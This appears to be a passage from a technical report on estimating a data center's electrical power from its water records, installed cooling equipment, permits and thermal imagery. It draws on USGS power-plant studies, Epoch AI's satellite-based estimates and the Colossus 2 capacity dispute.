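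The difference is far larger with once-through cooling, in which a site pumps water from a river, lake or sea, warms it and returns it. If the water warms by 10 °C, removing 100 MW takes about 207,000 cubic metres a day, around 50 times the tower's makeup. None of it evaporates on the site, although the warmer river then evaporates somewhat faster. An inspector can learn little about power from a withdrawal record at such a site without a record of how much the water warmed. With both, the inspector can apply the coolant formula to the water passing through the site.

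The amount of water a power plant withdraws and consumes depends heavily on its cooling system. Harris and Diehl (2019), in *Withdrawal and Consumption of Water by Thermoelectric Power Plants*, estimated water use at 1,122 American plants in 2015. Once-through plants on fresh water withdrew about 55 billion US gallons a day and consumed 1 percent of it. Plants with cooling towers withdrew 2.1 billion gallons a day and consumed 71 percent of it, while generating almost three times as much electricity.

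### A test on more than a thousand power plants

Those estimates come from a model that the US Geological Survey (USGS) built partly because existing records of power plants' water use were so inconsistent. Most of these thermoelectric plants use heat to boil water, drive a turbine with the steam and then condense it. The cooling system carries away the condenser's heat.

USGS's *Methods for estimating water consumption for thermoelectric power plants* (2013) explains the calculation. A heat budget for each plant estimates how much heat reaches the condenser, and a second model estimates how much water evaporates per unit of that heat in the local weather. Multiplying the two gives consumption. Harris and Diehl list the weather inputs as wet-bulb and ordinary air temperature, water temperature, wind speed and elevation. The reasoning is the same as in the example above, but goes from energy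 to water.

The first step is harder for a power plant than for a computing site. Based on the 2015 totals, plants with cooling towers evaporated about 0.7 litres of water per kilowatt-hour generated for gas combined-cycle, 1.5 litres for coal and 1.9 litres for nuclear. Much of the spread comes from differences in how much of the fuel's heat goes to the condenser rather than into electricity or up a chimney. A computing site has no such split because nearly all its electricity becomes heat.

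*Withdrawal and consumption of water by thermoelectric power plants* (Diehl and Harris, 2014) modelled water use at 1,290 plants in 2010. It estimated that each day the plants withdrew 129 billion gallons (488 million cubic metres) and consumed 3.5 billion gallons. The withdrawal that operators reported to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was about 24 percent higher than the modelled figure, and the consumption they reported was about 8 percent lower.

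The 8 percent error is for a national total, where plants that report too much offset plants that report too little, so the error at a single site can be larger. Diehl and Harris also calculated the lowest and highest physically plausible water use for each plant. Plants that reported plausible values for both withdrawal and consumption generated less than half of the electricity.

*A comparison of three federal datasets for thermoelectric water withdrawals* (Harris and Diehl, 2017) shows the disagreement at individual plants more clearly. It compares the model's estimates of 2010 withdrawals with the EIA's figures and a separate USGS compilation. At about 54 percent of plants, the largest available value was at least twice the smallest. The three national totals ranged only from 129 to 158 billion gallons a day, but adding up the smallest value at each plant gives 92 billion, and adding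 up the largest gives 196 billion.

### Bad reports or a bad model?

Another part of the mismatch arises because the model estimates only the water needed while a plant generates electricity, but many plants keep their pumps running at other times so that they can start quickly. Harris and Diehl's 2015 study cites an estimate that 32 percent of thermoelectric withdrawals occur while plants are generating nothing. If that were true of the 2010 data, accurate reports would exceed the model by about 47 percent, so the 24 percent excess is not by itself a sign of misreporting. Idle pumping explains mismatches in withdrawal much better than mismatches in consumption, because little water evaporates when there is no heat to remove.

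The model also has errors, some of which come from the fuel and generation figures that operators report. Of the 1,061 non-nuclear plants modelled for 2015, 271 had at least one month with an unrealistic efficiency, such as burning fuel while generating nothing or generating more electricity than the fuel could supply. Many reports of burning fuel without generating electricity were genuine, because some plants burn fuel to keep a turbine spinning in reserve. When Harris and Diehl left out the implausible months, total condenser heat changed by about 0.2 percent. At 28 plants, though, it changed by more than 5 percent, and they found grounds for a correction at only six of those. An accurate total therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for the plant an inspector is checking.

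The model's treatment of blowdown is another weak point. For plants with towers, the model calculates withdrawal as a multiple of consumption, and in the 2015 results this multiple is about 1.4 for every major fuel. That is equivalent to assuming 3.5 cycles of concentration everywhere. A plant that ran at 2 cycles would accurately report withdrawing 43 percent more water than the model predicts.

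Later revisions give a rough idea of the model's overall error. Harris and Diehl's paper estimated that 1,122 plants withdrew 103 billion gallons a day in 2015 and consumed 2.7 billion. USGS (2021) revised those figures to about 96 billion and 3 billion for the same plants. The consumption estimate therefore changed by about a tenth, more than the 8 percent gap between the model and the reports in 2010, so that gap is not evidence that operators underreport.

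USGS's *Thermoelectric-power water use reanalysis for the 2008-2020 period by power plant* (2023) gives monthly water-use estimates for 1,360 plants without relying on the operators' water reports. The estimates still depend partly on other data from operators. USGS's *Thermoelectric Power Water-Use Model* (2025) lists the EIA's survey forms, which operators fill out, as the source for fuel, generation and equipment. An operator who misstated the fuel data could therefore change the model's estimate without changing the reported water figures.

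The evidence that reported water figures are unreliable is stronger. Sjöstedt, Rushforth and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Thermoelectric Power Plant Operations and Water Use Reporting Methods*, studied 157,452 monthly records covering 434 plants from 2015 to 2020. Operators must report how they obtained their water figures, such as by measurement or estimation. Estimated withdrawals were consistently higher than measured ones, and average water use could differ by orders of magnitude between reporting methods, even after adjusting for differences in generation.

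Sjöstedt and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict each plant's water use and tested which factors most affected its predictions. For consumption, the reporting method mattered slightly more than the cooling technology, and both mattered more than the amount of electricity generated. This makes it harder to trust power figures inferred from such reports. The water estimates could still be right, because plants that measure their water may differ in other ways from plants that estimate it. The month of the year also ranked high for consumption, which is consistent with weather changing the rate of evaporation.

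The same study introduced a simple test of whether a record makes sense. A plant can't generate for longer than its cooling system runs, so Sjöstedt and colleagues calculated:

power-cooling ratio = hours of generation ÷ hours of cooling

They estimated the hours of generation by dividing the month's electricity by the plant's rated summer capacity. They then divided these hours by the hours of cooling and rejected a record if the ratio was 1 or more, which is impossible, or 0.1 or less, which means that the cooling ran at least ten times as long as the generator. About 84 percent of the records passed. An earlier method by Peer and Sanders (2016), which removed statistical outliers, kept far less of the same data.

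| How the operator got the water figure | Share of records the test rejected |
|---|---|
| Measured | 15% |
| Estimated | 17% |
| Permitted value, not measured | 27% |
| Other | 33% |

Measured records did only slightly better than estimated ones, perhaps because the test checks operating hours, not water volume. A record with the right hours would pass even if its volume were wildly wrong. The test also rejected 77 percent of the nuclear records, although nuclear plants are among the most closely regulated. Almost all of the rejected nuclear records exceeded the limit by 12 percent or less. Sjöstedt and colleagues think this was most likely because the reactors produced slightly more than their rated summer capacity, so a full month of generation appeared to take more hours than the month contains. An inspector of computing sites could make the same mistake by treating a rated figure as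 a hard limit.

In October 2026, the group published a larger collection, which Sjöstedt, Rushforth and colleagues (2026) call *An Operationally Plausible Thermoelectric Power Plant Water Use Dataset*. It covers monthly withdrawal, consumption and generation from 2014 to 2024, filtered with the same ratio. Anyone can now check how steady a given plant's water use per kilowatt-hour is from month to month, which is what an inspector would need to know about a single site. (The water terms remain easy to confuse. In the guide to the variables, the definition beside "withdrawal rate" is for discharge, and the one beside "discharge rate" is for consumption.)

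Bad or incomparable reports seem to be a bigger problem than errors in the model. The model's total for consumption changed by about a tenth when USGS revised it, while reported and modeled values for individual plants often differ by a factor of two or more, and many reports fall outside ranges that already allow for uncertainty in the model. But none of these studies had accurate meter readings from a large sample of plants as a reference, and Sjöstedt and colleagues point out that finding every error would require visiting each plant to take measurements. The comparison mostly shows how unreliable water figures can be when they come from forms that nobody checks against a meter, so it doesn't give an error figure that an inspector could apply to a well-metered computing site.

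According to the USGS's *National Handbook of Recommended Methods for Water Data Acquisition*, people who collect water data from power plants record withdrawal, evaporation and return flow separately, and also collect power generation data for quality assurance. They use the electricity figure, which they trust more, to check the water figures. An inspector looking for an undeclared load has to do the reverse and trust the water figures more than the declared power.

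### What computing companies report

The usual published figure for a computing site is WUE, in litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. If the example site has 87 MW of IT power and sends all its heat through towers, its WUE is about 1.4 when counting only evaporation. Counting makeup water instead gives 1.9 at 4 cycles and 2.9 at 2 cycles. The site could honestly publish any of these figures, depending on whether it counts evaporation or makeup and how it treats its water.

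Companies count water differently. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* reports that thirteen of the twenty largest data center operators publish both a WUE and a PUE for their whole fleet. Some base the WUE on withdrawal and some on consumption, and for others the basis is unknown.

Published values for water use per kilowatt-hour also vary widely. The Executive Brief's *Amazon reports 2.5 billion gallons of datacenter water use in 2025* repeats Amazon's comparison with its rivals, which gives 0.19 litres per kilowatt-hour for Meta in 2024, 0.27 for Microsoft in 2025 and 1.15 for Google in 2024. Amazon has an interest in the comparison, but a sixfold range is too large for differing definitions to explain. Google's figure is not far below what full evaporation would give, while Meta's and Microsoft's are so low that most of their heat must leave without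 evaporating water.

This spread causes more error than anything in the tower calculation. At Meta's average rate of water use, the example site would use about 400 cubic metres a day. An inspector who assumed that towers removed all the heat would infer about 13 MW from that figure and miss the other 87 MW. Water records can therefore give a fairly safe lower limit on power, but they can give an upper limit only if the inspector knows how the site rejects the rest of its heat.

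Google's company-wide figures allow a rough test of how well water use predicts electricity use. According to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons of water in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that electricity consumption grew 39 percent, to 43.6 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours). Google therefore consumed 0.95 litres of water per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with 0.98 in 2024. Someone who knew the 2024 ratio and the 2025 water figure would have estimated about 42 TWh of electricity for 2025, 4 percent below the reported total.

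That is better than one might expect, but it covers only one company over one year, and errors at individual sites probably cancelled out, as they did for the power plants. The ratio also doesn't transfer between companies. Applied to Amazon's 2.5 billion gallons, it would give 10 TWh, which is less than a quarter of Google's electricity and surely far too low for the largest cloud provider.

A real test would compare water and electricity figures site by site. Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) lists electricity consumption by facility, with a total of 18.4 TWh for 2024. However, nobody appears to have done for computing sites what the USGS did for power plants. The comparison would be useful even with honest operators, because it would show how much WUE varies between similar buildings in similar weather.

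### Which water belongs in the calculation?

A single water record can leave out most of the water a site uses. Trellis' *Sip or guzzle* reports that Google's data center in Douglas County, Georgia, withdrew 422 million gallons in 2021, of which only 13.2 million were drinking water and the rest was treated wastewater. The total is about 4,400 cubic metres a day. Under the same loose assumptions as before (2 to 6 cycles, 75 to 95 percent evaporation), this implies that the site was rejecting 65 to 137 MW of heat. An inspector who had only the drinking-water bill would have estimated 2 to 4 MW.

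Company totals can have a milder version of the same problem. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says that the company replenished about 7.7 billion gallons, or 78 percent of its freshwater consumption. This implies that it consumed roughly 9.9 billion gallons of fresh water, about a tenth less than the 10.9 billion total.

An inspector can just as easily count too much water. Most power plants use water to generate the electricity that a data center buys, and some published "water footprints" include it. Water that evaporates at a power plant carries away that plant's heat, so it doesn't belong in the computing site's heat balance. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) cites a calculation by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao, based on Meta's 2025 disclosures, that this indirect use was about 24 times the water used at Meta's data centers. He cautions that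 the ratio may not hold for other companies. An inspector who included indirect use at Meta's ratio would estimate about 25 times the site's actual power.

### The unbilled water in Fayette County

Even a utility's own meter readings can be incomplete. *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026) describes a data center campus that QTS is building south of Atlanta. In May 2025, the Fayette County water system wrote to QTS that it had found two connections it wasn't billing for. According to the letter, staff hadn't known about one, and the other wasn't linked to QTS's account. More than 29 million gallons had gone through them, and the county charged QTS $147,474.

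The county has since taken back part of this account. Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) says the letter was unclear and attributes the problem to a changeover to smart meters, during which some meters stayed on the old system and dropped out of billing. In The Citizen's *Behind Fayette’s QTS Water Controversy*, the county administrator, Steve Rapson, says staff had inspected the installation and believed the new system was reading the meter. QTS paid the bill promptly, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it was hiding anything.

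The details are still unclear. The water system's director told Skibell that the bill probably covered about four months, while Rapson described a reading of roughly 15 million gallons that covered six. The county says it charged $6.46 per thousand gallons, twice its normal rate, but at that price $147,474 pays for only 22.8 million gallons. The figures would be consistent if the county charged the double rate for a little over half the water and the normal rate for the rest. If a utility can be this unsure about its largest customer, an inspector should probably ask for raw meter readings as well as bills.

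QTS says the water went to temporary construction work, such as concrete and dust control, and that its cooling system recirculates water without consuming it. County officials list similar uses, as well as truck washing, toilets for thousands of workers, and the first filling and testing of the cooling systems. QTS expects each finished building to use about as much water as four households.

An inspector who assumed that all 29 million gallons had gone into cooling towers would have inferred a load of 13 to 28 MW if the water was used over four months, or 9 to 19 MW if it was used over six. By QTS's account, none of it was used for evaporative cooling. If the campus had used cooling towers, an inspector relying on the utility's billing records could have missed a load of that size for months. The Citizen reports that the campus now has 13 water connections, and an inspector would need to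 know what each one supplies.

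## What does installed cooling equipment reveal about power?

QTS expects its campus in Fayette County to evaporate almost no water, so an inspector is unlikely to learn much about its power from the water bill. But its chillers are outdoors, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes them among its examples of chillers visible from space.

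An inspector can put a rough upper limit on a site's power by counting its installed cooling equipment. The limit is good enough to expose a large exaggeration, but it is much less useful for finding an undeclared load, because most sites can reject more heat than they produce.

Epoch AI has the best-documented version of the method. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch senior researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains that the group uses a site's power to estimate its computing capacity and cost. It often has little direct information about power, so it looks at the cooling.

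### From a satellite image to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment in the image. Cooling towers usually form rectangular clusters with a few large round fan openings. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over a coil full of refrigerant, are long boxes with a grid of small fans. The Federation of American Scientists report describes 50-centimetre pixels as sharp enough for most features of a data center, but seeing the small fans on a chiller generally requires pixels finer than 30 centimetres.

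Next, the analyst counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and each unit's floor area. Moving air carries the heat away, so a unit with more or larger fans can usually reject more of it. Epoch AI puts the counts and measurements into a regression, a formula it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One version predicts an air-cooled chiller's cooling capacity from its number of fans, and a separate version covers cooling towers.

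Two formulas then convert cooling capacity to power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling equipment must remove along with server heat. Its value is between 1 and the peak PUE.

An image of the example site might show 58 chillers, with a capacity estimated by the regression at 1.65 MW each, or 96 MW in all. With an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.2, the site has 87 MW of IT power and 104 MW of facility power. With the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for most smaller companies, facility power would be 122 MW. The choice of PUE changes the estimate by 18 MW, almost as much as the undeclared 20 MW turbine from the earlier example.

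### Google's towers in Omaha

Epoch AI used a model to estimate the cooling capacity of one building at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives the towers a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 US gallons of water a minute. The cooling industry has a standard way to turn such a flow into heat, using a unit called the cooling tower ton:

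| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flow to tons | 144,480 ÷ 3 gallons a minute per ton | 48,160 tons |
| Tons to heat per hour | 48,160 × 15,000 BTU | 722 million BTU an hour |
| Heat per hour to power | 48,160 × 4,396 watts | 211.7 MW |

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which is partly luck. At 30 centimetres a pixel, a 5.5-metre fan is about 18 pixels wide, so misjudging the width by one pixel changes the calculated fan area by 11 percent. If capacity rises in proportion to area, the estimate changes by 23 MW.

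The permit figure is also less certain than it looks because it is a flow of water, not a measurement of heat. The standard conversion assumes that the tower cools the water by 10 °F, or 5.6 °C. If these towers cooled the same flow by 8 °C, they would reject about 305 MW. The conversion also assumes a chiller. Of the 15,000 BTU per hour in a tower ton, 12,000 come from the building and 3,000 from the compressor. The towers could therefore serve about 169 MW of load in the building if Google runs compressors in Omaha, or all 212 MW if it doesn't.

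The building seems to need less than half of this cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts its IT power at 79 MW. Applying the formula to 210.5 MW, with an overhead between 1 and 1.2, would give 175 to 211 MW, more than twice as much. Epoch AI also used regulatory filings and chip data, and presumably gave them more weight. If both of its figures are right, Google could double the building's IT power without adding a cooling tower.

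### How far to trust the estimates

Omaha appears to be one of two cases in which Epoch AI had a true cooling capacity to compare with its model, and Epoch AI calls both matches near-perfect. In other cases, it compared the model with another reference, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips on site. The model's figures were 77 to 118 percent of those references.

These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference data, along with theoretical considerations. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest error was higher before the tuning, and its earlier analysis of how fast companies build data centers reported errors of up to a factor of 1.5. A fairer test would use sites that were not used in the tuning. Many of the reference figures are also estimates, and none of the comparisons Epoch AI describes uses readings from a site's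 electricity meter.

Epoch AI expects larger errors at new sites than it found in its tests. It says that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that gives a range of 71 to 140 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value lies outside it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, covering 95 percent of cases would require a factor of about 1.7, or 60 to 170 MW. Errors this large would make it impossible to detect an extra 20 MW at the example site.

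Product specifications leave room for still larger errors. The same unit can reject up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or half as much, depending on how the operator runs it. Fan speed is one reason, and as the Federation of American Scientists report points out, nobody can read a fan's speed from an ordinary satellite photograph. It also gives a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Epoch AI's estimates of Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, against a published expectation of 300 MW. (Its author had worked on Epoch AI's images, so this isn't an outside audit.)

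### Mistaken and missing equipment

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which also have large fans but evaporate no water, so they reject much less heat per fan.

Epoch AI caught this error because the answer was absurd. A smaller error, such as one that turned 60 MW into 100 MW, might have gone unnoticed. An inspector would want drone footage or a building permit to confirm the type of equipment before trusting any number that depends on it.

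Some data centers, including Amazon's standard design, have no visible cooling fans outside to count, yet a building of this type can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design, though Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as operators pack more power into the same space. The gap is serious for now, since the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is an Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power.

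Estimates of a facility's power are more reliable when they draw on several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, which uses air-cooled chillers, Epoch AI compared power figures from six sources. Some were direct reports, and others were its own estimates from cooling equipment and chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. They agree fairly well, although the highest is 37 percent above the lowest.

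### The dispute over Colossus 2

The method had its most public test in January 2026, at a second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. On January 17, Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later, Epoch AI replied on X that the site was running but would probably not reach 1 GW until May. It said the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, "even in winter conditions".

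The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling capacity at 350 MW. A copy of the story on 3DTested includes both posts but no reply from xAI.

Epoch AI's conclusion would hold even if the equipment could reject twice as much heat as the model predicted, because the total would be 700 MW, still well short of 1 GW. With that margin of error, a claim of 500 MW would have been much harder to reject. The chip count supports the same conclusion. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a 2026 filing for its stock market listing, gives about 210 MW for the site's first 110,000 chips, or 1.9 kW each. At that rate, 550,000 chips would draw about 1,050 MW, so 350 MW of cooling could support only a third of them.

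SpaceX's filing says that Colossus 2 brought a second cluster of 220 MW online after the first, and that a further expansion of more than 400 MW was not yet fully operational. The two clusters total 430 MW. The company claims about 1.0 GW as of March 31 for both Memphis sites together. Musk may have meant that combined figure in January, but his post named only Colossus 2, and the total dates from ten weeks later.

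SpaceX calculates the 1.0 GW figure by multiplying the number of installed chips by the power each chip draws with its supporting hardware. The figure excludes cooling and power distribution losses, and the company states that it doesn't represent actual electricity consumption. An inspector who treated it as declared facility power would be comparing the wrong quantities.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) now gives this history of the site:

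| Date | Cooling equipment | IT power in use |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW | Not yet operating |
| October 19, 2025 | Consistent with the first cluster | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | More chillers, and a large array of dry coolers nearly complete | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | First array operating, second about half built | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Enough for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |

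The chiller count, at least, seems reliable, because SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* separately counted 119 on August 22, 2025. It also put their capacity at roughly 200 MW.

Epoch AI assumes that a site's IT power is 1.14 times the power of its AI servers. Multiplying the company's figures of 210 and 430 MW by 1.14 gives the IT power entries of 239 and 490 MW, so these entries are not fully independent of the company's own numbers. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to check them. The most informative comparison is from June, when Epoch AI estimated from the cooling that the site could support about 850 MW, 10 percent less than the 946 MW it had derived from server power.

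Epoch AI's forecasts were less accurate than its reading of the images. In November 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. It then revised the forecast to May, which was about right. By its later account, the site passed 1 GW between early April and mid-June.

A smaller discrepancy remains between SpaceX's reported capacity and Epoch AI's figures. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* gives the capacity as 1.4 GW, citing the company's second-quarter report. If SpaceX measured this in the same way as before, it would correspond to about 1.6 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 946 MW and 340 MW for the two Memphis sites, or about 1.3 GW in total. Chips that are installed but not yet running could explain the gap, as could equipment somewhere else, but an inspector would have to ask to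 find out.

### Why capacity is a loose limit

Installed cooling equipment limits the power a site can sustain, but the site may use less than that limit. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers it tracks use, on average, 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At the example site, equipment sized for 100 MW would then be consistent with an average draw of 60 to 80 MW, which leaves room for another 20 to 40 MW.

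New buildings can mislead an analyst even more. In April 2026, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was operating at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch had expected the site to reach 600 MW on April 1, and moved the date to late May. Epoch's estimate had been two or three times too high, depending on whether the 600 MW included cooling and other overhead. Thermal images can help analysts avoid this kind of error.

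Spare equipment loosens the limit further. Operators install more units than they need so that they can repair one without shutting down servers. If the example site had 12 spare chillers of 1.65 MW each, they could reject about another 20 MW of heat, enough to handle the undeclared turbine's whole output without any new equipment.

The power limit implied by a count of the coolers is much higher in winter than in summer. Manufacturers usually rate cooling equipment for hot days, but the heat a dry cooler can reject is roughly proportional to the difference between the temperatures of the incoming liquid and the air. With liquid at 50 °C, that difference is 15 °C on a 35 °C day and 30 °C on a 20 °C day, so the same cooler can reject about twice as much heat on the milder day. An operator could therefore run an undeclared load through the winter and switch it off in summer.

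Newer chips will complicate the conversion again. According to Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that its next systems would accept cooling water as warm as 45 °C and so would not need water chillers. The institute's title adds that data centers still need them. But wherever warmer water lets operators replace chillers with dry coolers, or reject more heat through each cooler, a regression fitted to data from older operating conditions will underestimate the load that a given set of fans can serve.

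This makes the method much better at catching exaggeration than concealment. Musk claimed about three times the power that the visible equipment could support, and spare chillers couldn't explain that gap. An operator with an undeclared load understates its power, but surplus cooling doesn't prove this, because a site with an accurate declaration can have it too. If a site declares 100 MW and has 350 MW of cooling, an inspector has a good reason to visit, but the operator may have installed the cooling early for an expansion, as xAI seems to have done that January.

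Watching for changes in cooling equipment is more promising. Suppose the example site has 58 chillers and the inspector later sees 70 of the same model. Cooling capacity has risen by 21 percent, whatever the capacity of one chiller, so the largest uncertainty in the regression no longer matters. If the declared power hasn't changed, the inspector can ask what the new units are for. This method can miss an increase in power if the site already had enough spare chillers to handle it, or if the operator brings in mobile coolers between images. Epoch AI mentions mobile coolers as one way Colossus 2 might reach its planned 1.5 GW.

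### What permits add

Permits can list equipment that is hard to identify from above, sometimes before it is installed. Google's cooling towers appear in an air permit because droplets that escape from a tower leave fine mineral dust when they dry. A regulator uses the flow of water through the tower to help estimate the amount of dust, and an inspector can use the same flow to estimate the tower's cooling capacity.

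Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers release no such droplets, so an air permit is less likely to list them, but it will usually cover the site's diesel generators. Epoch AI uses the number and size of these generators for a second estimate of the site's power, because operators often buy enough backup to run the whole site at its peak. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that. Building permits and applications for gas turbines can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

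The main weakness of a permit is that it describes a plan, which the company may change, so the equipment on site may not match. According to a Federation of American Scientists report, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at the first Colossus site, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. By October, satellite images showed 12, within the 15 that xAI was by then allowed to keep permanently. The same comparison would work for cooling towers. Anyone could count them from above, so an operator who left some off an application would risk being caught.

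Access to permits also varies. Epoch AI finds many in the online databases of American local governments, but some places publish nothing. A state could presumably withhold its records to protect a site from scrutiny.

### From 10 MW to 0.1 MW

So far, the inspector has known where the site is. Recognizing an unknown one gets harder as it gets smaller, because the cooling starts to look like ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment at three sizes with what American commercial buildings have:

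| IT load | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

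A 10 MW facility can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of cooling towers would look unusual. At 1 MW, the chillers resemble those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 0.1 MW facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its outdoor cooling units look ordinary.

The step from 10 MW to 1 MW may be less sharp than this suggests. By these figures, only 3 percent of buildings have central chillers, the same share as for towers on buildings up to 18,500 square metres, so a chiller plant on a small building is also somewhat unusual. Chillers would still be a poor search tool, because the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and 3 percent of them is almost 180,000. A 10 MW facility also doesn't need towers. The chillers at Colossus 2 can handle about 1.65 MW each, so six of them would be enough, and six chillers behind a warehouse would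 be weak evidence of such a facility.

The experimental evidence is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four facilities are too few to locate a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure depends on this single analysis.

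The Federation of American Scientists report is more cautious. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and says analysts probably cannot reliably find even those from images alone unless they have some idea where to look. This seems closer to how Epoch AI works, since Epoch usually starts from a news story, a company announcement or a permit and then looks for the building.

An undeclared load is even harder to spot inside a known site. Six chillers on an empty plot might attract attention, but next to the example site's other 58 they would look like routine spares.

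## What can thermal images show about a site's power?

An ordinary photograph would show the example site's six extra chillers but not whether they were running. A thermal image might, because a chiller that is rejecting heat is warmer than an idle one. Thermal images are good for telling whether equipment is on but poor for measuring a site's power in megawatts, mainly because most of the site's heat leaves in moving air, which a thermal camera barely detects.

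### From radiance to temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. A thermal camera records radiance, the energy that reaches it from each patch of the scene in a certain band of wavelengths, and software converts this to a temperature. Over all wavelengths, a surface radiates:

power per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

T is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units), and ε is the emissivity, the fraction of the theoretical maximum radiation that a surface gives off. Gravel and concrete have an emissivity of about 0.9. Polished metal can be below 0.1, so a hot, shiny duct may look cold.

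An analyst who assumes the wrong emissivity gets the wrong temperature. In *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, a study of an American uranium plant, Bernstein (2001) found that a 5 percent change in emissivity shifts a roof's calculated temperature by 2 to 3 °C. Humidity and haze can also shift the calculated temperature. Analysts deal with this by comparing an object with its surroundings in the same image, which works if the air is equally hazy over both.

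Sunlight and wind change the real temperature of the surface. Bernstein estimated that the sun can warm a roof by 10 to 15 °C, while a steady wind of 6.7 metres a second can cool it by about 15 °C. Using night images removes the sun's effect, but the only way to avoid the wind's effect is to discard images from windy days.

Each pixel also averages everything inside it, so a small hot object is hard to distinguish from its cooler surroundings. Zhang (2000), in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, expresses the detection limit as an area multiplied by a temperature difference. For Landsat-5, an American satellite with thermal pixels 120 metres wide, the limit was 7,000 to 14,000 square metre-degrees. A cooling tower with an 80-square-metre opening and a plume 10 °C warmer than the air falls well below that limit, at 800 square metre-degrees. Thermal pixels are usually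 coarse because thermal wavelengths are about 20 times longer than those of visible light, so an equally sharp image from the same height needs an aperture about 20 times wider.

### The heat a camera misses

Even a perfectly accurate surface temperature does not measure heat flow. Suppose one of the example site's chillers rejects 2 MW of heat and has a 30-square-metre top that is 15 °C warmer than its surroundings. The extra radiation from the top is about 2.5 kW, or roughly an eighth of one percent of the heat rejected. The fans blow nearly all the rest away in air, which hardly radiates at the wavelengths the camera records because it is mostly nitrogen and oxygen.

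As with coolant in a pipe, the heat carried by the air leaving a chiller depends on both its flow and its temperature rise. At best, a thermal image roughly indicates the temperature rise. If the fans run at half speed, 1 MW warms the air as much as 2 MW does at full speed, so two chillers with the same surface temperature could differ in load by a factor of two.

If the undeclared turbine from the earlier example raised the site's load by 20 percent, air that used to warm by 10 °C would warm by 12 °C at the same fan speed. An error in the assumed emissivity could produce the same 2 °C difference. In practice, the fans would probably speed up and remove much of the extra warming.

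Cooling towers are a little easier because the air leaving them often contains fine droplets. Zhang explains that droplets radiate over a continuous range of wavelengths, some of which pass through the atmosphere. Water vapour radiates only at particular wavelengths, which the cooler vapour above it absorbs. The camera therefore detects the white part of the plume but misses the rest, even where it is still warm. The size of the white part depends on the weather as well as the load. Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers produce no such plume.

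### Plumes, ponds and hot roofs

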